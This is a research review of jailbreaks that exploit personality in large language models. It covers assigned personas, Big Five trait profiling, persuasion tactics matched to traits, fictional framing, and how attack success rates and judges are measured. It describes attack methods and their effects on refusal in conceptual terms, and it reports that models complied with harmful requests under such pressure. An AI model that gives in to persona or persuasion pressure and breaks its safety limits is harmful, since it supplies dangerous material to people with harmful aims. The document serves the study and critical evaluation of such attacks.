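# Jailbreaks that exploit personality traits in large language models

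## What a personality-based jailbreak is

A personality-based jailbreak is an attempt to make a large language model answer a harmful request by changing or exploiting the personality it shows. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some attackers give the model a character to play. Others infer from its answers the personality it already shows, then choose social pressure to match. In both cases, the attacker wants the model to comply because doing so fits the character. Much of the research examines the suspicion that models that behave agreeably or follow instructions very closely are easier to persuade to answer harmful requests.

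After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it on sample answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, so that it helps with most requests and refuses some. The part of this training that concerns harm is called safety training. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The model under attack is called the target model. In many experiments, a second language model, called the attacker model, writes the attacker's side of the conversation.

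Developers offer adjustable personality as a feature, so they can't simply forbid personas to prevent jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for how its models should behave, divides those rules into hard limits, which no user or outside developer can override, and defaults, which they can. Tone and style are defaults, while refusing to help build a bomb is a hard limit. OpenAI presents the rules as a target and grants that its models do not yet meet it everywhere. A personality-based jailbreak uses the model's adjustable personality to get it to break a hard limit.

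Most of the studies describe personality with the Big Five, the standard trait model in psychology. It rates a person on five scales: openness (curiosity, a taste for new things), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness, and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Agreeableness matters most here. An agreeable person covers a colleague's shift, assumes that a stranger's odd request has a decent explanation, and would rather drop an argument than win it. A disagreeable person haggles, asks why you really want something, and is comfortable saying no. It is natural to guess that agreeable people are easier to exploit, but whether the same is true of language models has to be tested.

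When applied to a model, the trait words describe only its output. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave seven psychological questionnaires to nine recent models and warned against reading the scores as internal psychological states. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) treats the Big Five only as a ready-made set of variables for changing a model's behaviour in a controlled way while the attack stays fixed. Here, a persona is a character or role that someone tells, trains or steers a model to express, and a personality profile is a set of trait scores that a researcher assigns to a model from its answers or behaviour. A model with no assigned persona is in its default state, which some papers call "vanilla".

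### Who sets the personality

A model can take on a personality through the user's messages, the system prompt, or a change to the model itself. Different people control each of these.

Anyone using a chatbot controls the user's messages. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before those messages, usually comes from the deployer, the company that built a product on the model. Suppose an airline tells its customer-service bot to be warm and accommodating. A passenger who wants to misuse the bot cannot edit that instruction and may never see it. If an experiment shows that an accommodating system prompt weakens refusals, the airline learns about the effect of its own choices, but the passenger learns only that some products may be easier to misuse than others. However, someone who pays for programming access to a model can write both the system prompt and the user's messages.

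The two kinds of text also carry different authority. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above developers' and developers' above users', and trains its models to resolve conflicts in that order. In the October 2025 version of the rules, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe. Under these rules, a persona in either place should leave the refusals intact. But a persona in the system prompt has more authority than the same words from a user, so an experimenter who puts it there is testing a stronger position than an ordinary user has.

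Changing the model itself requires access to its internals, through methods such as further training or activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) while it runs. Only the developer can do this to a closed model, but anyone can do it to a model with downloadable weights. An attacker with that much access hardly needs a personality, because they can train the refusals away directly, and people have published models altered in this way. Experiments that change personality inside the model are useful mainly for showing how traits and refusal relate within the network. They are a poor guide to what happens in a chat window. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of personas by danger under system prompts did not predict their ranking under steering.

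### Where the idea came from

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) brought persona attacks to wide attention. People had been writing role-play jailbreaks by hand, which took hours. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 write them instead, then tested them on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B. They used one request for each of 43 categories of harm and collected 45 answers per category from each model. Adding a persona raised the share of answers that a judge labelled harmful from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna, and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2.

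Those models have long been superseded, so the figures are little evidence about current systems. The paper's headline result is a 185-fold increase for GPT-4, but the baseline rate of 0.23% was only two harmful answers out of 860 (20 answers to each of 43 requests). One more would have cut the ratio by a third. The persona also went into the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna but into the user's message for Claude 2, which had no system prompt. Because both the model and the position differed, Claude 2's higher rate doesn't show which position is more dangerous.

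*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, December 2025) proposed the newer name "psychological jailbreak" for attacks that first profile the target and then fit the pressure to that profile.

### Reading an attack success rate

Nearly all of this research reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the target complied or answered unsafely. The judge is normally another language model or a trained classifier, because having people read thousands of answers would be too slow and expensive. A figure such as "90% ASR" on its own leaves out much of how it was measured.

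An attack success rate (ASR) depends first on the choice of requests. AdvBench, a widely used set, contains 520 requests, of which 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness in a model can be counted many times. Other sets include questions that models answer without any jailbreak. An ASR means little unless the model refuses most of the same requests when they are sent without the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models. They found that Vicuna-7B already answered 24% of 50 unmodified AdvBench requests, according to a judge model that rates whether an answer is specific and convincing. An attack with a 30% ASR on those requests would have added only six percentage points.

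The judge can matter more than the attack does. One of the eight methods translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. Nguyen and colleagues scored it at 96.0% with a judge that looks only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with the judge that looks for specific and convincing content. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 selected answers had merely translated the request back into English. Nor is one judge simply stricter than another. A set of persuasive rewordings, a near relative of the attacks in this report, scored 52.7% with the judge that looks at content and 6.7% with a trained classifier. (The model that judged content had also written the rewordings, which is one reason for caution about the higher number.)

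The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, ninety tries give about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. Nguyen and colleagues showed this effect by sending Llama 2-7B 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The model had failed on none of them in a single pass. Over 100 passes, the content judge counted at least one harmful answer for half the requests, and an informal check by hand found 42%. If a study gives its attack twenty tries and its baseline one, the difference in their results therefore reflects the number of tries as well as the method.

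In conversations, the measured success rate also depends on which replies are scored. Under any-turn scoring, an attack succeeds if the judge flags any of the target's replies, while under final-turn scoring only the last reply counts. On the same set of conversations, the any-turn rate is always at least as high as the final-turn rate, and it may be far higher if a target complies once and then goes back to refusing. Some attacks, including Liu and Lin's, stop at the first reply judged successful. This makes sense for an attacker, but it leaves unknown whether the target would have gone back to refusing.

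Chance adds its own error. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent requests, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% ASR on 100 requests has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. Another attack that scores 90% on a different 100 requests is not clearly worse. The standard error is larger near the middle of the scale. At an ASR of 50%, it is 5 points with 100 requests and 7 points with 50 requests. The formula also fails when all 100 requests succeed. It gives an error of zero, although an attack with a true rate of 97% would succeed on all 100 about one time in twenty.

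The standard error depends on how many of the answers are independent. Shah and colleagues scored 1,935 answers per model, and with $n$ at 1,935 the standard error on GPT-4's 42.48% is about 1.1 points. But those answers came from only 43 requests, and answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. With $n$ at 43, the standard error would be 7.5 points. For predicting how the attack would do on new requests, the right standard error is between the two, probably nearer the larger. These estimates don't account for errors by the judge, which do not shrink as the sample grows.

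### Answers that only look harmful

Judges often err in a consistent direction, and a body of research examines these errors. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The model did not refuse, but its full answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to help.

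To find out how common this was, they paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks, then ran nine automated judges on the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searches for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average. GPT-4 with a popular judge prompt scored them 0.21 too high, and OpenAI's moderation filter scored them 0.16 too low. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, was off by about 0.01. It gives refusals a zero and scores other answers by averaging two ratings, how specific the answer is and how convincing it is.

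They also proposed that the overcounting happens because jailbreaks make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so it had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that best suppressed refusals in ordinary models tended to degrade Dolphin's answers the most. Those jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions the most.

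It is less clear how far this applies to personality-based attacks. The damage was most obvious with odd encodings of the request, and the two methods that stayed effective under StrongREJECT both use a language model to write fluent prose, as personality-based attacks generally do. But a persona can also lead a model to agree enthusiastically and stay in character for a paragraph without providing any usable information. Souly and colleagues give an example of such a reply, which the moderation filter scored as fully jailbroken.

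The judge in the 2023 persona study, a GPT-4 prompt called PICT, missed about a third of the answers that the researchers had labelled harmful, so Shah and colleagues called their figures a lower bound. If the error rates from their 300 hand-labelled answers held for GPT-4's answers, the true rate would have been nearer 60% than 42%. Souly and colleagues, however, found that PICT scored answers 0.23 too high. These findings can both be right because Shah and colleagues were checking for harmful content of a given kind, such as a sexist paragraph, while Souly and colleagues were checking whether an answer would be useful to someone with a harmful aim. The two standards differ widely for persona attacks, which in 2023 did best at drawing out xenophobia, sexism and disinformation.

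Judges have improved since. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits each request into parts and scores the answer on each part. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless answers in one set and 3.9% in the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, did worse. On the set with outright refusals removed, people agreed with only 65% of the successes it reported. Even the lower error rates add up under any-turn scoring. If a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 45% of harmless ten-reply conversations. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because replies within a conversation resemble each other, so the real figure should be lower. Still, judge error alone can produce a substantial ASR in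 long conversations, and researchers can check for this by scoring harmless conversations of the same length.

### How researchers score a model's personality

Studies that link personality to jailbreaks measure a model's personality in one of two ways. The more common way is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The Big Five Inventory, for example, has 44 short statements, and the respondent rates agreement with each from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the scores on statements worded against the trait, then averages the items for each trait. The other way is to have a judge model score the target's traits from its answers to open questions or from part of a conversation. Liu and Lin used this second method.

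Recent studies seem to disagree about whether personality scores are stable. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured each model's default personality five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. Shao and colleagues found high agreement between repeated runs. About 82% of the time, they could also tell which of the nine models had filled in a questionnaire, compared with 11% for guessing. But in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models the same questions in 250 different orders and found that the scores changed substantially. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Letting models reason step by step before answering increased the variation.

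Differences in set-up explain most of the conflict. Shao and colleagues sent every question as a separate request with no memory of the others. Tosato and colleagues asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, so a new order changed what the model had read before each answer. Scores tend to stay the same when the model reads identical text, but may change when the context does. Shao and colleagues also found that switching from English to Chinese lowered agreeableness scores and raised dominance. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several methods and found questionnaire scores the most sensitive to rewording, though the paper was promoting a rival method based on internal activations. A jailbreak is itself a large change of context, so a personality profile taken in an ordinary opening exchange may not describe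 the model ten turns later.

Questionnaires have other limitations. In the study by Shao and colleagues, 13% of items still had no valid answer after five attempts, because the model refused, called the item inapplicable to an AI, or returned something unusable. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 38%. Most of the nine models also scored high on agreeableness, and their scores varied less than people's do. This makes it hard to test whether more agreeable default models are easier to jailbreak, which is one reason researchers assign personalities to models instead of comparing their default ones.

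The two scoring methods can also disagree. *Stable Personas* (2026) tracked models playing assigned characters through long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the models' answers to questionnaires about themselves barely changed, but observer ratings of how strongly the text expressed the character fell, by 2.7 to 4.0 points for the most intense personas. A questionnaire given late in such a conversation would suggest that the persona was still in effect.

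The most important question about agreeableness is whether the scores predict behaviour at all. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it raises self-reported agreeableness by about half a standard deviation. They then gave twelve assistant models tasks that measure risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (here, dropping an answer to conform to the user's opinion). Only about a quarter of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but did not change its sycophancy.

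Even in people, a Big Five trait's correlation with any particular behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested eleven models with questions about the specific behaviour. Within a single conversation, the answers predicted the model's later behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link for sycophancy collapsed. Assigning a persona made the self-reports steadier but did not bring behaviour into line with them. Neither study used harmful requests, so neither shows whether agreeable models are easier to jailbreak. But sycophancy is about the closest harmless equivalent of giving in to an attacker, and a model's agreeableness score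 barely predicted it.

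## Why an assigned personality might weaken refusal

Liu and Lin theorize that language models learn how people respond to social pressure from the text they are trained to predict. Much of that text shows people giving way, such as employees who yield to a manager, guests who would rather not argue, and group members who go along with the rest. A model that predicts such text well has learned these patterns, including which kinds of people give way most easily. Liu and Lin argue that later training strengthens the patterns by rewarding human-like, consistent replies. If a prompt then casts the model as someone compliant and the user applies pressure, the most likely continuation may be that the character gives in, even if the request is harmful. On this account, the model must either break character or break its safety rules, and its training has made it less likely to break character.

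The idea that models simulate characters has decent support. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents evidence that models learn to simulate many characters from human text, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. This is surprising if the training teaches only a coding habit, but less surprising if it makes the assistant more like someone who would sabotage code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it doesn't imply that a compliant character will override safety training. Refusing harmful requests is one of the assistant's trained traits, and an assigned persona might replace the assistant or only be a role the assistant plays.

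There is less support for the claim that models pick up human weakness under pressure. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran a classic conformity experiment in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. Human subjects go along with the group about a third of the time. Three open models did so less than 1% of the time when the prompt didn't mention psychology. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83% of trials on the textbook version, sometimes after stating the right answer, while the two Llama models still almost never conformed. gpt-oss-120B's conformity looks more like imitation of an experimental subject, a role the prompt had to supply, than a standing weakness.

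Staying in character does not reliably override safety training, either. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while judge models deducted points for lapses. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models did worst with traits such as deceitfulness, often substituting crude aggression for scheming. The drop may simply reflect that villains are harder to write, and the test did not ask for dangerous information. An agreeable character is also much closer to the default assistant than a villain is, so playing an agreeable character creates no conflict until the harmful request arrives. Still, the drop is evidence against a general rule that models stay in character at the expense of their training.

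### What the probability condition leaves to test

Liu and Lin express the vulnerability as an inequality:

$$P(\text{comply} \mid \text{persona, pressure, request}) > P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{persona, pressure, request})$$

The inequality means that a model given the persona, the pressure and the harmful request is more likely to comply than refuse. This only restates what a successful jailbreak is. The inequality would also hold if a string of gibberish that happens to defeat refusal replaced the persona and the pressure, so an experiment that confirms it shows that the attack worked, but not that personality was the reason. An attacker who can retry many times can succeed even when refusal is more likely than compliance.

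*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) argues formally that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, adversarial prompts can bring it back. The paper cites malicious personas as a real-world case. Its argument gives a reason to expect some persona to weaken refusal, but no reason to expect an agreeable one to work better than a rude one.

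The testable parts of the theory are two further claims. The first is that a model given one trait complies more often than a model given another when the request and the pressure are the same. The second is that pressure matched to a trait works better than unmatched pressure. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, agreeable personas might comply more under every kind of pressure, in which case the attacker gains nothing by matching the pressure to the trait.

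Matching a tactic to a persona is also easy to confuse with picking a good tactic. If one kind of pressure works best on every persona, an attacker who always uses it will beat one who picks at random, even without matching. To tell the two apart, a researcher can try several kinds of pressure on each of several personas and check whether the most effective kind changes from one persona to the next. Liu and Lin ran a test like this on GPT-4, with 11 personas and all the tactics in their list. They report that success rates varied with the persona and were highest where tactic and persona were compatible. This is their most direct evidence for matching, but a high success rate for one pairing isn't enough to show it, since a tactic that is strongest on every persona will also do best on the weakest one. The ranking of tactics has to change between personas. Their other result, that the attack's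 success rate fell from 88% to about 53% when they replaced its profiling step with random or fixed strategies, is harder to interpret because the drop could come from worse tactics as easily as from lost matching.

### How two effects combine

Even a very large joint effect of persona and pressure is weak evidence for matching. The reason is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. Refusal and compliance are equally likely when the log-odds are 0, and refusal is about 55 times as likely when they are 4.

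The following numbers are invented. A model starts with a refusal score of 4, so it complies with 1.8% of harmful requests. A persona alone lowers the score by 2, which raises compliance to 11.9%. Pressure alone lowers it by 1.5, which raises compliance to 7.6%. Together they lower the score to 0.5 and raise compliance to 37.8%.

The persona alone raised compliance by about 10 percentage points, the pressure alone by about 6, and the two together by 36. In this example, each had exactly the same effect on the log-odds whether or not the other was present, so the larger combined increase doesn't mean that the pressure suited the persona. It arises because a given shift in log-odds changes the percentage much more when compliance is near 50% than when it is close to zero.

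If matching has a real effect that subtracts 1 more when persona and pressure occur together, refusal falls to −0.5 and compliance rises to 62.2%. The gap between 37.8% and 62.2% is the evidence for matching, and researchers can find it only by measuring all four conditions: neither, persona alone, pressure alone, and both. If a study reports only the rise from 1.8% to 62.2%, readers can't tell whether matching contributed or two unrelated effects added up.

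Some evidence suggests that log-odds are the right scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as narcissism by combining examples in the prompt with activation steering. A formula that adds the two effects in log-odds predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. However, the study measured the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, and neither intervention was social pressure, so additivity is only a sensible starting assumption here.

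The same caution applies to combined attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the hypothesis that techniques that fail on their own can succeed together because safety training didn't cover the combination. That may be right, but weak techniques can also succeed together because their small effects add up.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split four role-play prompts into a persona, a fictional scenario and a set of output instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on three small open models with 457 harmful requests. The right-hand column below shows the results predicted by adding the effects of the individual parts in log-odds.

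| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Expected from addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | – |
| Persona | 17.7% | – |
| Scenario | 19.3% | – |
| Output instructions | 26.4% | – |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 24% |
| Persona and output instructions | 50.9% | 32% |
| Scenario and output instructions | 65.8% | 35% |
| All three | 80.2% | 41% |

Every combination far exceeded its prediction. The predictions are rough, because effects that add in log-odds for each request need not add once averaged over different models and requests, but gaps this large probably reflect real interactions. But they are not evidence that matching a prompt to a trait helps. The personas were professional roles rather than Big Five personalities, and the parts of each prompt came from a single story, which makes more sense whole than in pieces. To test matching, Chowdhury and colleagues would have had to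 pair the persona from one story with the scenario from another.

### Other explanations

An older explanation, which does not rely on social psychology, comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long superseded. Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two objectives against the third. The researchers explained the best-known role-play jailbreak of the time this way, as a dense set of instructions for playing a character. They also showed that a jailbreak could work without a character. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests, and when the researchers reversed those instructions, it answered none of the requests.

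Competing objectives and social imitation are hard to tell apart because a persona prompt is also an instruction. A model told that it is cooperative may cooperate because it is simulating a cooperative person or because it is following the instruction. Bose's test of one-sentence personas had this problem. When another party asked for a favour that required some sacrifice, the agreeable persona always agreed and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first. Traits clearly changed the answers, but the disagreeable persona's description had more or less told the model to disagree.

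An experiment could separate the social imitation and competing objectives accounts by conveying agreeableness through a character's history and habits, without any wording that amounts to an order to comply. A rise in compliance with harmful requests would then favour social imitation. If compliance rose only with explicit wording, or increased with the firmness of the instruction to stay in role, that would favour competing objectives. Both accounts give some reason to expect models that follow instructions better to be easier to jailbreak, so evidence of that pattern would not distinguish between them.

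Fictional framing may also weaken refusal. A story can make harmful text seem appropriate, as something a character says or a plan the plot requires, whatever the character's personality. If this is the main cause, a scenario with no persona should account for most of the increase in compliance, and changing the persona's traits should make little difference. The results from Chowdhury and colleagues fit the first prediction. The persona alone raised compliance by less than four points, while the scenario and output instructions without it reached 65.8%. Adding the persona to those still raised compliance by another 14 points. The study didn't vary the persona's traits, so its results don't test the second prediction.

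When role-play defeats refusal, the model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction loses its influence on the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on harmful requests with those on harmless requests about the same topics. Where role-play had defeated refusal, the difference kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request itself but only 9–14% at the point where the answer begins. Where refusal survived the role-play, it kept 26–30% at that point. Part of this pattern arises because these models process text in order, so text placed after a request can't alter the activations at the request. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that framing works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model. Either competing objectives or social imitation would explain the pattern.

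The last competing explanation is that a persona makes the prompt unlike those on which the model learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues called the general problem mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model first learned from, so the model can handle many prompts on which it never learned to refuse. Their main example was requests written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A persona changes the prompt much less than Base64 does, but *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* offers a similar explanation for its results, that safety training may not carry over evenly from one system prompt to another. If so, a persona's traits matter less than how unusual the persona is, and opposite personalities could weaken refusal equally.

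The most suggestive result comes from Bose, where gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one version of the task, it refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Both personas lowered refusal in all four versions, even though they had pushed the model in opposite directions on the costly favour. Distance predicts this pattern, but a pure agreeableness effect does not. However, the result comes from one model, and dividing points between groups is harmless, so fewer refusals may only mean less excess caution.

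Bose also points out a missing control, a persona with a name but no traits. If the name alone weakened refusal of harmful requests as much as either personality did, the cause would be having a role at all. If the agreeable persona weakened refusal more than the name alone and the disagreeable persona weakened it less, the trait, or the wording used to convey it, would be part of the cause.

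## Persuasion experiments that assign no personality

To tell whether pressure works better on an agreeable persona, researchers need to know how much the same pressure moves a model with no assigned persona. Several experiments supply that baseline, though most were designed to test whether tactics that psychologists have documented in people also work on language models.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (pointing to what others do) and unity (appealing to a shared identity). The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the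 principle and a control prompt, similar in length and tone, that left it out. They sent each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

Both requests are mild, especially the insult, since the user asks to receive it. Many pharmacies sell lidocaine creams without a prescription. The model already complied in about a third of the control conversations, so the experiment tested persuasion on requests that the model did not consistently refuse. The judge model checked only whether an answer gave a lidocaine synthesis, not whether the synthesis would work.

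The control rates also varied widely, from 0.7% to 99.9% for the drug request, depending on which principle the control prompt had to match. None of these prompts used the principle in question, so changes in supposedly neutral wording moved compliance by as much as 99 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Liking had no measurable effect on the drug request because compliance with its control prompt was already close to 100%. Commitment produced the largest gains, but its control was a poor match because the model first granted a milder request in the commitment condition and had no earlier exchange in the control. The model may have been following the example of its earlier answer as much as honouring a commitment.

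The 28,000 conversations used only 14 pairs of prompts, and the gain ranged from −0.3 points for one pair to 99.3 for another. If each pair counts as one observation, the average gain of 39 points has a standard error of about 9 points, so the average over many such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to nearly 60 points. Meincke and colleagues found an average gain of 28 points when they used three other insults and two other drugs.

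A pilot on the larger GPT-4o found a much smaller effect. In 22 of 49 combinations of request and principle, the model either always complied with the control prompt or never complied with either prompt. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The average gain across all 49 was no more than about 6 percentage points.

### Newer models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They dropped the insult and asked about six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. These are their makers'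 smaller models, and stronger ones have come out since, but this is the best evidence that ordinary persuasion still makes models with no assigned personality more likely to comply.

The size of the gain depends partly on the choice of substances. The researchers picked ones that models in a pilot neither always refused nor always explained. This avoids the floor and ceiling effects of the GPT-4o pilot, but it also puts compliance near the middle of the scale, where a given shift in log-odds changes the percentage most. The shift that raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% would raise a 1% compliance rate to only about 2%.

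The figures also seem to include partial answers, which leave out details such as quantities or temperatures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news report, describes the 35.3% as compliance "in some capacity". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so they had to make the pressure subtler. The 16-point gain is therefore an average over prompts that the researchers had adapted to avoid detection. Clumsier flattery might have no effect or reduce compliance.

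Persuasion can work on larger models too. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model press another, over five turns, to write an essay against a scientific or historical consensus. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each served as attacker and target, with ten conversations for every pairing and topic. Success rates ranged from 0% when Grok attacked itself to 65% when Opus attacked itself. More than half of the conversations about creationism and about a flat earth produced an essay, but only 1 of the 90 about Holocaust denial did. Some of the 0% rates occurred because the attacker refused to argue the case, so they do not all show that the target was robust.

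The experiment tested more than persuasion, because the attackers had instructions to recast the essay as fiction if the target kept refusing. Nogueira and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the target produced the essay at any turn, although targets often softened or withdrew it later. As targets, Opus produced the essay in 51% of conversations, Qwen in 24% and Grok in 11%. The experiment did not measure the models' personalities, so these rates do not show that Opus has a more accommodating character. The developers may have set different limits on what their models will write.

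### When the attacker can keep trying

Attacks that try persuasive wordings until one works have much higher success rates. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, compiled the list of tactics that some later attacks use. They took 40 persuasion techniques from fields such as psychology, communication and marketing, sorted them into 13 strategies, and trained GPT-3.5 to reword harmful requests using any technique on the list. They first tried 33,600 rewordings of 42 requests on GPT-3.5. The model refused all the plain requests, but at least one rewording succeeded in each of 14 categories of harm.

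For the main test, they retrained the rewording model on 230 of those successes and used it to attack five models with 50 AdvBench requests. An attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the top score for harmfulness. The attack succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama 2-7B, 94% against GPT-3.5 and 92% against GPT-4.

Each trial ran through the 40 techniques until one worked, and the attack had up to ten trials, so it could send up to 400 rewordings of each request. If every rewording had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 0.6% would be enough to reach 92%. The real chances varied widely, and on GPT-3.5 the best techniques worked more than 60% of the time in some categories. Still, the 92% rate shows only that some wording worked for nearly every request, not that persuasion usually works. On Claude 1 and Claude 2, three trials produced no successes.

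Zeng and colleagues suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. They based this on the early trials, in which GPT-4 complied more often than GPT-3.5. After three trials, GPT-4 had complied with 88% of requests and GPT-3.5 with 86%, a difference of one request out of 50. After ten trials, GPT-3.5 had the higher rate.

Extra tries also complicate the results of Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*. They had a model without safety training reword each of the 520 AdvBench requests seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles. They counted a success if any of the seven rewordings worked, but tried the plain request only once. The middle column below shows the highest success rate that could be expected from seven independent tries of the plain request,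 given its rate on one try.

| Target model | Plain request, one try | Plain request, seven tries at most | Any of seven persuasive rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 78% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 10% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 79% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 81% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 5% | 29.4% |

For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, rewording clearly raised the rate more than extra tries alone would have. For the other three models, extra tries could in principle explain the whole increase. They probably don't, because a model's answers to the same request tend to agree, but only a control with seven neutral rewordings would show this for certain. The rates were also measured largely by searching for stock refusal phrases, the kind of method that overcounted badly in the tests by Souly and colleagues.

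Other attacks did as well or better on the same six models without Cialdini's principles. PAIR, which has a language model keep revising the prompt, averaged 70%, compared with 45% for the rewordings that used those principles. Logical appeal, a technique from Zeng and colleagues' list that relies more on argument than on social pressure, averaged 48% alone.

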